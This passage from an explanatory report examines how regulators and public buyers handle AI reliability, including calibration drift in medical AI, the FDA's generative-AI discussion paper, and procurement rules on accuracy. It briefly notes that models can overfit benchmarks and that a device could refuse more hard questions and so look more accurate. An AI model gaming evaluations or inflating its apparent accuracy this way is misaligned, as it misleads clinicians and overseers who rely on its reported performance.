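Article 72 of the AI Act will add a similar duty for high-risk systems. Providers will have to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that it still meets the act's requirements, including accuracy, though Article 72 does not mention calibration either. For most AI medical devices, the duty will apply from August 2028, unless the reform of the device rules first exempts them from the act's main duties.

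Article 26 of the act also requires organizations that use a high-risk system, such as hospitals, to monitor its operation and, where relevant, inform the provider. They must keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for a model that predicts whether a patient will develop cancer within two years, because the hospital could delete the model's stated probabilities before it learned the outcomes.

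González and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act and the FDA's change control plans both emphasize continuous monitoring, but neither makes clear what counts as a deterioration in performance. They want manufacturers to define this before approval, including the metrics, the weight of each, the size of a substantial change and the statistical test for it. They would also require a rule for updates that help some patients and harm others. Setting these criteria in advance is sensible because a manufacturer that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can easily choose one it has not crossed.

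Great Britain's post-market regulations, in effect since June 2025, require manufacturers to run a surveillance system under a written plan and to report serious incidents to the MHRA, normally within 15 days. Like the EU rules, they apply to devices in general and do not set a calibration measure for AI.

The MHRA has also studied monitoring through its AI Airlock, a program in which companies work through regulatory problems with the agency. The pilot included a service from Newton's Tree that monitors AI products in hospitals for drift. Such projects can inform later guidance but do not create duties for other manufacturers.

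*Sharp focus* (Harvey, 2026) argues that the UK, the EU and the US all moved oversight of medical AI toward real-world use during 2026. Harvey thinks this could benefit patients and developers, but only if someone enforces and funds the monitoring. He also warns that a decline in performance can go unnoticed for months.

### What studies of drift have found

The classic evidence comes from models of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In 2017, Davis and colleagues reported on seven models they had built from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested over the following nine years. All seven maintained their discrimination but increasingly overestimated risk. This growing overestimation was closely linked to a fall in the rate of kidney injury, much as in the retinal example. The neural network and the random forest, which combines many decision trees, stayed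 better calibrated than the regression models, so the type of model affects how quickly calibration fails.

A model can perform poorly at a new site, as Epic's sepsis model did at Michigan Medicine. In 2021, Wong and colleagues found that its calibration there was poor and its discrimination was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 the developer had reported. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. They compared settings and did not measure change over time, so their results do not prove that the model had once worked well at that hospital.

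A second study of the same model did measure change. Across 24 US hospitals, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified because the remaining patients were sicker. The hospitals could count alerts immediately, but they needed patient outcomes to find out how many were false.

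In 2025, Subasri and colleagues tested a way to respond to drift in models that predict death in hospital, using records of about 143,000 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their monitoring system checked for shifts in the input data without waiting for outcomes, and updating the model when it detected one improved predictions during the pandemic. They reported the improvement mainly as better discrimination, so the result is weaker evidence that the updated probabilities were well calibrated.

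Most devices on the market have little public evidence of this kind. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Three had evaluations of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The review suggests that hospitals often lack a good baseline for measuring drift, though it did not measure drift itself.

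Recall records provide only limited evidence about calibration drift. Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices authorized by the FDA had a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. These early recalls may reflect weak testing before sale more than gradual change, although a device can also lose calibration on its first day at a new hospital. The recall categories do not separate miscalibration from other errors, and a manufacturer that never compares its device's predicted probabilities with outcomes is unlikely to find a calibration problem that would lead to a recall.

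## How do the rules apply to generative AI?

US device law applies to generative AI, as it does to any other software, when the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The FDA has no binding rules for generative AI as a class. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the agency considers testing generative AI devices for false confidence, missed emergencies and unnecessary refusals, but the paper does not change FDA policy.

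Testing for false confidence is harder with language models than with earlier devices, because a language model does not normally calculate the probability that its written answer is right.

### Why a written answer has no ready probability

The imaginary retinal device chooses between "disease" and "no disease", so it can give a probability for each. A large language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of that exact text:

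P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The probability a model assigns to a text measures how likely the model is to produce that exact wording, not how likely the text is to be true. Suppose a doctor asks about a patient with a cough and a fever, and the model would write "Pneumonia" 40% of the time, "This is probably pneumonia" 30%, "The likely cause is pneumonia" 20% and "Bronchitis" 10%. The model names pneumonia 90% of the time, but its most common wording has a probability of only 40%. Long answers get even lower probabilities. If each of 40 tokens has a probability of 95%, the whole text has a probability of about 13%, however accurate it is.

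Even the 90% describes only what the model tends to write, not how often patients like this one have pneumonia. A written answer can also be partly right, for example if it names the right drug but the wrong dose, so someone has to define what counts as correct before anyone can measure calibration.

### Four substitutes

Developers use four main substitutes for the missing probability.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
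|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | A question with a few short answers to choose from | A probability for each answer | Later training can distort them, and some vendors do not supply them |
| Stated confidence | The question and a request to state confidence | A number or a phrase such as "fairly sure" | The model generates it as text, and it is often too high |
| Agreement among samples | The same question, asked several times | The share of answers that agree | The model may repeat the same mistake |
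| A checking model | The question, the answer and sometimes reference documents | A score or a warning | It may share the first model's mistakes |

Token probabilities work best when the answer is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice exam. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's expected calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after the later stage of training that makes a model more useful to the public. Another difficulty is that when a model writes out its reasoning and ends with "so the answer is B", the next token is almost certain to be B, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

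Measuring agreement requires software that can recognize when two answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped sampled answers by meaning and measured how widely they spread across the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If seven of ten answers are pneumonia, two are bronchitis and one is heart failure, H is about 0.80. If all ten agree, H is 0. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, since the 95% Wilson interval for seven out of ten is about 40% to 89%. If the model learned something false in training, it may give the same wrong answer all ten times, and H will be 0, the best possible score.

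A model that checks another model's answers has its own error rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the checker flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 170 answers, of which 80 are wrong, and passes 830, of which 20 are wrong. The error rate is 10% before checking and 2.4% among the answers that pass. But if the manufacturer measured the 80% on a different model's mistakes, the checker may do much worse on mistakes that it and the model being checked both make.

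A developer can recalibrate any of these scores. If answers on which nine of ten samples agree prove right 75% of the time, the device can display 75% for those answers. The correction holds only for similar questions, so a manufacturer that corrects its scores using exam questions still has to test them on what patients and doctors type.

### Results on medical questions

*Large language model uncertainty proxies* (Savage et al., 2025) compared three of these methods on open-ended patient cases, using GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4 and Llama 2 (both 2023), and Llama 3 (2024). Agreement among samples was best at separating right answers from wrong ones. Having a GPT model judge whether answers agreed gave discrimination of 0.66 to 0.74 and accurate calibration. Measuring agreement by the mathematical similarity of the texts gave slightly better discrimination, 0.68 to 0.79, but poor calibration. At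 these levels of discrimination, many wrong answers still get high scores. The models' stated confidence was consistently too high.

Stated confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o (2024) answered 74% correctly with an average confidence of 63%. Qwen2-7B (2024), a much smaller model, answered 46% correctly with an average confidence of 76%, so a hospital choosing between the two by stated confidence would have picked the less accurate one. GPT-4o's average confidence was only 5.4 percentage points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, the largest gap of any model tested.

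*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot et al., 2025) tested 12 models on questions that included some with no correct option. The models often answered these confidently anyway.

The models in these studies are at least two years old, so the figures do not describe the products on sale in December 2026. More recent evidence is not clearly better, since the conversational model in the 2026 primary care study was no more accurate when it was more confident. Results from written cases may therefore not carry over to real patients. A buyer needs measurements for the version it will use, on the kinds of questions it will ask.

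A reporting guideline can make such measurements easier to judge. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) extended TRIPOD+AI to language models in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. They ask researchers to report the model's version, the prompts, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies. They also ask how researchers obtained any probabilities and chose any thresholds. Temperature matters because near zero, ten samples will nearly always agree, even when the model has little basis for its answer. But as with TRIPOD+AI, researchers can follow the guideline without testing calibration.

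### The FDA's two axes

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on August 18, 2026, states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and that it does not address whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance followed years later. The agency's plan for fiscal 2027 includes draft guidance on generative AI, so a first version could come sooner this time.

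The FDA suggests judging the risk of each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring list its four positions:

- giving information without directing the user, such as a risk score for future heart problems
- giving information that directs an action, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care
- taking action under a clinician's supervision
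- taking action alone

The second axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA places advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid and advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain much higher, though both only provide information. Among unsupervised actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

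Neither axis measures how often the device is wrong, so a chatbot that gives bad advice on chest pain in 1% of cases would have the same position as one that does so in 20%. The position would help determine how much evidence the manufacturer needs, and that evidence should show the difference. But Covington notes that the FDA does not specify what evidence it would expect in each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III.

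The FDA would judge a function by what it does, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a directive answer less directive. A patient may begin by asking what a drug is for and, ten messages later, be told to stop taking it, so the FDA is considering testing whole conversations. It may also treat functions for patients as riskier than the same functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognize a wrong answer.

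### Uncertainty, refusal and escalation

Before sale, manufacturers would test the device on a set of benchmarks and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The FDA compares this to how the medical profession examines and supervises doctors. Manufacturers would test the device as configured for use, since prompts, reference documents and safety filters can all change how the underlying model behaves.

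Innolitics lists ten elements the FDA might include in the benchmarks. Four of them bear directly on uncertainty.

| Element | What the test would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognizing and escalating emergencies | How quickly the device escalates, and whether it does so too rarely or too often |
| Staying within scope | Whether users can push the device outside its intended use, and whether it refuses questions it should answer |
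| Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Changes in the answer across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |

Here the FDA names calibration as something to test in its own right and treats false confidence as a safety failure. Its January 2025 draft listed calibration analysis as one option among several. But the new element concerns the device's behavior, so a manufacturer could probably satisfy it by showing that the device indicates when experts disagree, without displaying a probability.

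Measuring how well a chatbot escalates emergencies requires two error rates, the share of emergencies it misses and the share of other cases it escalates unnecessarily. Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms to a chatbot and 20 of them need emergency care. A chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency department misses nobody but sends 980 people there unnecessarily. One that sends 19 of the 20, along with 98 of the others, misses one person but makes far fewer unnecessary referrals. If a manufacturer reported only the share of emergencies caught, the first chatbot would look better.

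When a generative AI device refuses to answer, it raises the same coverage problem as other devices that abstain, but the manufacturer may not control when it refuses. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the developer of the underlying model can influence this. An update to that model could make the device refuse more of the hard questions and so appear more accurate.

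Repeated runs matter because devices with the same average can fail in different ways. Suppose two devices each give a safe answer 95% of the time. The first fails at random, so any question goes wrong about once in 20 attempts. The second always fails on the same 5% of questions. If testers ask each question ten times, the first device will give at least one unsafe answer on about 40% of the questions, and the second on only 5%. Checking whether repeated answers agree can help catch the random errors but not the consistent ones.

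OpenAI measured this kind of variation in *HealthBench* (2025), a test built from 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. It reported the average score and also the score of the worst of 16 answers to the same conversation. On that worst-answer measure, OpenAI's o3 model (2025) scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o, though its worst answers still scored clearly below its average.

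### Who decides whether an answer is good enough?

There may be no single correct text to compare an open-ended answer with. The FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". According to the law firm WSGR, the agency also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be with the care a patient would otherwise get, such as a delayed appointment or no treatment.

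The choice of comparator could decide the result. Suppose a panel gives safe advice in 98% of cases, a median clinician does so in 92%, and patients who look after themselves act safely in 75%. A device that is safe in 90% of cases would fail the first two comparisons and pass the third. Comparing the device with self-care is reasonable where patients have no doctor, but much less reasonable if the device replaces visits they would otherwise have made.

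Manufacturers also need a way to grade thousands of answers. Badano, who leads an FDA research team, told a meeting of an FDA advisory committee that expert review is clinically relevant but costly and subjective. Standard benchmarks allow large comparisons, but models can overfit to them, doing well on the test and worse elsewhere. Grading by another model needs careful oversight. Under the discussion paper, graders would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, even if they are language models.

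After the benchmarks, the manufacturer might run the device on past patient records, or in a clinic with its answers hidden from staff. It might also have trained actors converse with the device, have clinicians review real cases, or run a prospective study, though the FDA does not expect every device to need one.

### Monitoring after sale

If the FDA accepts less certainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards, manufacturers could use three methods that WSGR describes: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after major changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and checking for drift in inputs and performance. The FDA also asks whether software agents could do some of the monitoring, and how to evaluate those agents.

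Reviewing samples catches common errors but often misses rare ones. If 1% of conversations contain dangerous advice and clinicians review 200 a month, they have about a 13% chance of seeing none of it. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is about 82%, even though a device with a million conversations a month would give dangerous advice in 1,000 of them.

Innolitics argues strongly for the trade, because a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies bring AI devices to market, so it would benefit from a faster route. Its argument is persuasive for updates, which no earlier study could have covered. But monitoring finds a dangerous answer only after a patient has received it, so it is a poor substitute for testing beforehand how a device responds to emergencies.

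Many manufacturers will build devices on a model that another company can change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA wants advice on how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes. The agency also suggests a voluntary master file, where a model's developer would give the FDA confidential information and device manufacturers could refer to it in their submissions. According to Innolitics, the file could include known failures in health care and a commitment to announce updates. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

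### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and device companies all responded.

Provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of their devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is convincing for calibration, since a doctor who sees a few dozen answers a week cannot tell whether "90% sure" is right 90% of the time. It is less convincing for mistakes that depend on how a hospital uses the device, such as when it gives generalists software designed for specialists. The AMA, which represents US physicians, has called for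 risk-based oversight that leaves room for responsible innovation.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a manufacturer needs, but not to classify devices. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and model developers, wants objective criteria and worked examples because without them two companies could place similar products in different parts of the grid. The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage manufacturers to design products with the categories in mind rather than the risks.

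The Chamber objects to testing for general "competency" and prefers tests of the specific tasks a device will perform. For measuring uncertainty, this is sound, because a model may be well calibrated on drug interactions and badly overconfident on rashes. The Chamber also argues that the FDA should not presume that tools for patients are riskier, since a clinician may review the output before anyone acts on it. That argument holds for a tool that prepares questions for an appointment, but not for one that wrongly tells a patient the appointment is unnecessary.

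Some criticism concerns who the tests leave out. Ruttenberg (2026), in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, objects that the paper does not mention neurodivergent users. Ruttenberg, a neuroscientist and autism advocate, does not speak for patient groups in general, but the objection fits the FDA's own concern with differences between groups. A chatbot that judges urgency from how people describe their pain may misjudge someone who describes it unusually.

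After an advisory meeting in November 2024, the trade association AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated regulatory pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

### Has any regulator authorized such a device?

According to Innolitics, the FDA granted 510(k) clearance on December 23, 2025 to an UpDoc device that uses a language model. MedTech Dive reported after the discussion paper came out that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both reports could be true if UpDoc had clearance but was not yet selling the device, though MedTech Dive may have overlooked it.

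Innolitics describes the cleared function as narrow, supervised by clinicians, and built as a conversation around a fixed protocol. In such a design, the language model talks with the patient, but preset rules determine the medical decision. This avoids much of the problem of free-text uncertainty, because testers can check the rules completely. The model can still misunderstand the patient. If someone says "one-fourteen" and the model records 140, the device will apply the rules correctly to the wrong number. The clearance therefore shows that a language model can be part of a device, but it is not a precedent for clearing one that makes open-ended diagnoses.

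In Europe, a German product called Prof. Valmed received a CE marking as a class IIb device in 2025. It uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from medical sources, and it had to meet the same general rules on accuracy and performance as other medical software.

### Other regulators

South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety published a guideline on the approval and review of generative AI medical devices in January 2025, well before the FDA's discussion paper. The guideline explains how manufacturers can prepare their applications, but it is not legally binding.

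In the UK, the MHRA said in a 2023 post, *Large Language Models and software as a medical device*, that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer does not claim it can be used for medical purposes. A model developed or adapted for a medical purpose probably is one. The agency has also studied language models through its AI Airlock, whose pilot included an AutoMedica tool that answers clinicians' questions using medical guidelines. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

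Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration makes a similar distinction for software that writes notes during consultations. Such software is generally not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarizes what people said, but it generally is one if it suggests a diagnosis the clinician did not mention.

Whether these rules apply depends on how the manufacturer intends the product to be used, so the same model can be unregulated in a general chatbot and regulated in a medical product. A doctor who asks the general chatbot about a patient may get the same overconfident answer that the medical product would give, but from a product that no device regulator has reviewed.

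## What do buyers of general-purpose AI require now?

US federal agencies must ask for language models that acknowledge uncertainty, and public buyers in several countries ask suppliers for accuracy, monitoring and human oversight. But none of the main procurement rules sets a numerical standard for general-purpose models, so a buyer would often struggle to prove that a supplier had broken the rules.

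To prove a breach of a performance promise, a buyer needs a measure, a set of test cases and a pass mark. To act on the breach, the buyer also needs a remedy. The FDA's example of a fictional heart device had all four, including a 75% threshold for sensitivity and the possibility that the FDA would refuse clearance.

### The US order on truth-seeking

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles, ideological neutrality and truth-seeking. The truth-seeking principle requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

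This wording is narrower than it first seems, because it covers gaps in the evidence but not gaps in what the model has learned. If historians disagree about how many people died in a famine, reliable information is contradictory and the model's answer should reflect that. But suppose a user asks when a town's library opened, and the model gives a made-up date because it never learned the real one, which is in the town's records. The answer is untruthful, but an agency would find it hard to argue that reliable information was incomplete.

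The order does not require a confidence output either. A model that writes "sources differ" has acknowledged uncertainty, even if it does not indicate which source is more likely to be right.

The lack of a measure or pass mark looks deliberate. The order told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, to account for technical limitations, avoid "over-prescription" and let vendors comply in different ways. The order also gives outsiders no right they can enforce against the government, so a citizen who gets a false answer from an agency's chatbot cannot sue the agency under the order.

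### Two memoranda on federal contracts

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, turns the order into contract terms. Since December 11, 2025, agencies have had to include terms on the two principles in every solicitation for a language model. Where practicable, they should also amend existing contracts before using an option to extend them. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems or to models that an agency acquires under a free, open-source license.

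Agencies must ask a vendor for at least four things: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, resources for users, and a way to send feedback about outputs that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough for the feedback. A model card often includes benchmark scores, but the memorandum does not specify which benchmarks to use or what scores to reach.

An agency that wants more can ask how the model's standing instructions tell it to respond when information is incomplete or contradictory. It can also ask for scores on honesty or accuracy with "ambiguous versus straightforward questions". That comparison is useful because a model that added "the evidence is uncertain" to every answer could pass a test of ambiguous questions but would do badly on the straightforward ones. But the agency does not have to ask for these scores, and the vendor that supplies them may have chosen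 the questions.

M-26-04 is much firmer about the remedy than about the standard vendors must meet. Agencies should make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that an agency can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, a vendor that has had a reasonable period to fix the problem then pays the cost of removing the model. A vendor that knowingly misrepresents its compliance might also be sued under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover triple damages.

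Hickok (2026) criticized M-26-04 in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is fair if M-26-04 is taken alone, since its evidence comes almost entirely from vendors. But agencies also have to follow an earlier memorandum that gives them the right to run their own tests.

That memorandum is OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22. It covers AI contracts that agencies advertised from the end of September 2025, along with later renewals of older contracts. Those contracts must let the agency regularly monitor and evaluate the system's performance and risks, for example every quarter. When agencies run independent evaluations, they must use data they define themselves. The data should resemble what the system handles in real use, and the vendor should not have access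 to it.

Keeping the test data from the vendor guards against overfitting. If a model scores 95% on questions its developer has seen and 80% on new ones of the same kind, the agency needs to know the 80% figure, because its staff will ask new questions.

Unlike most of the other rules, M-25-22 provides for a test set, but it leaves the measure and the pass mark to each agency. OMB strongly encourages agencies to define performance measures in their contracts. It also encourages them to require vendors to meet a performance standard before deploying a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short. An agency that leaves these terms out may be unable to prove a breach, even if it finds that a model is wrong 20% of the time.

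Human review is covered mainly in a third memorandum, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Its minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about a person's benefits or safety, include testing before deployment, continued monitoring and human oversight. M-25-22 requires contracts to ensure compliance with these practices. But the agency's own staff do the reviewing, so if they approve every answer without reading it, the vendor has probably not breached the contract.

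Both purchasing memoranda still appear to apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists M-26-04 as in force until December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it. M-25-22 has no end date, and OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026) listed it as a current policy in July. Some agencies have taken further steps to carry out the memoranda, including the Department of Energy (2026), which made M-26-04 mandatory purchasing policy department-wide in May.

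### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that many federal agencies buy through. Its AI clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and is the closest thing the US government has to a standard contract term on the reliability of language models.

The clause is a "class deviation", which means GSA can use it immediately, before formal rulemaking. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product, including document and productivity tools, in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. M-25-22 exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. A writing assistant inside office software might therefore be exempt from the memorandum but covered by the clause.

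The accuracy requirement changed with each version. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system was truthful and acknowledged uncertainty. The June draft removed that qualifier, so contractors had to "ensure" both, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the June draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

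The final version restored a qualifier. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes it as requiring the contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to respond to factual questions and prioritize accuracy. The sentence continues "and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

Read literally, the second "must" requires the contractor to acknowledge uncertainty, which makes little sense when a model writes the answers. If the drafters meant the model, it is unclear whether "reasonable efforts", which appears earlier in the sentence, also limits this duty. If it doesn't, the duty is absolute. A contractor would argue that it does, with good practical reason, since no language model acknowledges uncertainty every time it should.

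Suppose an agency writes 400 test questions on which reliable sources conflict, and the model mentions the conflict in 300 of its answers. The rate is 75%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 70.5% to 79.0%. If the clause is absolute, the contractor has breached it 100 times. If it requires only reasonable efforts, the agency has to show that the contractor's efforts were unreasonable, and the 75% rate is not enough to decide that. If the contract had set a minimum of 90%, the whole interval would lie below it and the breach would be clear.

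The clause is stronger on testing and remedies. The government may run automated assessments of the model for truthfulness, bias, safety and other factors it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. Under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the contractor dealt with the performance problems.

Suspension is probably the easiest remedy for agencies to use, because they do not have to prove a breach. An agency that dislikes the 75% can stop using the model. But if it wants the contractor to pay for removing the model, it has to terminate for cause, which the contractor can contest. The clause also caps this liability at 25% of the affected order, so on a $2 million order the contractor would owe at most $500,000.

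Contractors must tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially degrades the performance or truthfulness of outputs. This resembles a duty to report drift, but "materially" has no numerical threshold, so a contractor could decide that a fall in accuracy from 92% to 89% does not count. A contractor that never compares versions may also not notice a decline. According to Wiley, contractors must also report material violations of the clause within 72 hours, but that too depends on someone recognizing the violation.

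Agencies could test a new model themselves if they had access to it before the old one was withdrawn. In its first draft, GSA asked contractors to make a reasonable effort to provide at least 30 days of overlap for a major version and 15 for a minor one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) says the final clause also combines notice of changes with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. It recommends the same structure to private companies, though few have GSA's bargaining power. Thirty days is long enough to repeat a set of factual questions but too short to check predictions whose outcomes take longer to learn, such as whether an application will succeed on appeal.

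### European contracts and the AI Act

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement give buyers more room to specify numbers. A community of public buyers and experts supported by the European Commission published the current version in March 2025. It has a full set of clauses for high-risk systems and a lighter set for other systems. Public buyers may use, change or ignore either set.

The full version follows the structure of the AI Act. The supplier promises an appropriate level of accuracy, and the two parties describe the levels and the measures in an annex. Other clauses cover technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. If a city writes "at least 92% of answers about parking permits correct, on 500 questions chosen by the city" in the annex, a supplier that gets 85% has clearly fallen short. A vague annex would leave the city with only the general promise of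 "appropriate" accuracy.

The clauses deliberately leave liability and payment to the main contract. If that contract has weak remedies, a city may be able to prove a breach but recover little for it.

The AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. These duties mostly concern documentation. Under Article 53, a developer must record how it trained and tested the model, along with the results of its evaluation, and give that record to the EU's AI Office or national authorities if they ask.

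The developer must give a shorter record to companies that build the model into their own systems, so that they can understand its capabilities and limitations. The act requires this record to include the tasks the model is meant for, the formats it accepts and the type of data used in training, but not an error rate. An ordinary office that buys access to a chatbot is not building its own system, so it may not be entitled to this record.

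A developer that produced no documentation would clearly breach Article 53 and could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer that fully documented a badly overconfident model could still comply. Any fine would also go to public funds, not to the buyer who relied on the model.

### Guidance in the UK and Australia

The UK government's *AI Playbook* (2025) gives civil servants ten principles for using AI, including understanding its limitations, keeping meaningful human control at the right stages and managing a system throughout its life. A procurement policy note, PPN 017, mainly covers whether suppliers used AI to write their bids or will use it to deliver a service. Both documents are guidance for officials, so they bind a supplier only if a department copies the relevant parts into the contract.

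Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses that agencies can paste into contracts, both for buying AI systems and for buying services from suppliers that use AI. The clauses cover matters such as disclosure, records, human oversight and testing. An agency can easily check whether a supplier that used AI disclosed it as promised. It is much harder to judge whether the supplier tested a system properly, unless the agency adds a measure and a pass mark to the contract.

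Process duties are generally easier to enforce than performance duties, which may be one reason governments have written so many of them. But a supplier can keep every required log and hand over every required document while its model gives wrong answers.

### Standards for buying, measuring and monitoring

IEEE 3119, a 2025 standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out a process for governments that buy AI, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. It is voluntary, and most of its steps are tasks for the buyer. A city that follows it should have better questions to ask vendors, but the city still has to decide how many wrong answers it will accept from the AI.

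The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two documents in 2026 that help explain why that decision is difficult. NIST develops measurement methods and does not regulate, so neither document binds suppliers.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. The difference affects how much evidence a test provides.

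Suppose a contract requires at least 75% accuracy. A vendor asks its model 100 questions ten times each and gets 800 right answers out of 1,000. If the vendor treats these as 1,000 independent cases, the Wilson interval is 77.4% to 82.4%, which is above the requirement. But if the model gives the same answer to a question every time, the vendor has only 100 independent results. The interval for questions like these is then 71.1% to 86.7%, which extends below 75%, so the test no longer shows that the model meets the requirement.

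Counting repeats of a question as new questions is the same mistake as counting one patient's two eyes as two patients. If the contract requires 75% accuracy on those exact 100 questions, the vendor has met the requirement. If it requires 75% on the questions that staff will ask, the vendor needs to test more questions, and repeating the old ones does not help. If it requires only "75% accuracy", the two sides can argue about which they meant.

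The second document, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, is more a list of open problems, such as the lack of agreed methods, than a monitoring procedure. A buyer therefore cannot write "monitor according to NIST" and expect the supplier to know what to measure, how often, and what to do when the results get worse.

The table shows what each instrument supplies before the buyer adds anything.

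| Instrument | Measure | Test set | Pass mark | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14319 and M-26-04 | None required; agencies may request benchmark scores | None | None | Termination for default; vendor pays removal costs |
| M-25-22 | Agency chooses | Agency's own data, hidden from the vendor | Encouraged, not set | Depends on the contract |
| GSA clause | Government chooses what to assess | Government may run its own | None | Suspension at any time; capped removal costs |
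| EU model clauses | Parties fill in an annex | Parties choose | Parties may set one | Depends on the main contract |
| AI Act, Article 53 | None for accuracy | None | None | Fines for missing documentation |
| UK guidance | None | None | None | None |
| Australian model clauses | Agency chooses | Agency chooses | None | Depends on the contract |
| IEEE 3119 and the NIST documents | Methods and advice | None | None | None |

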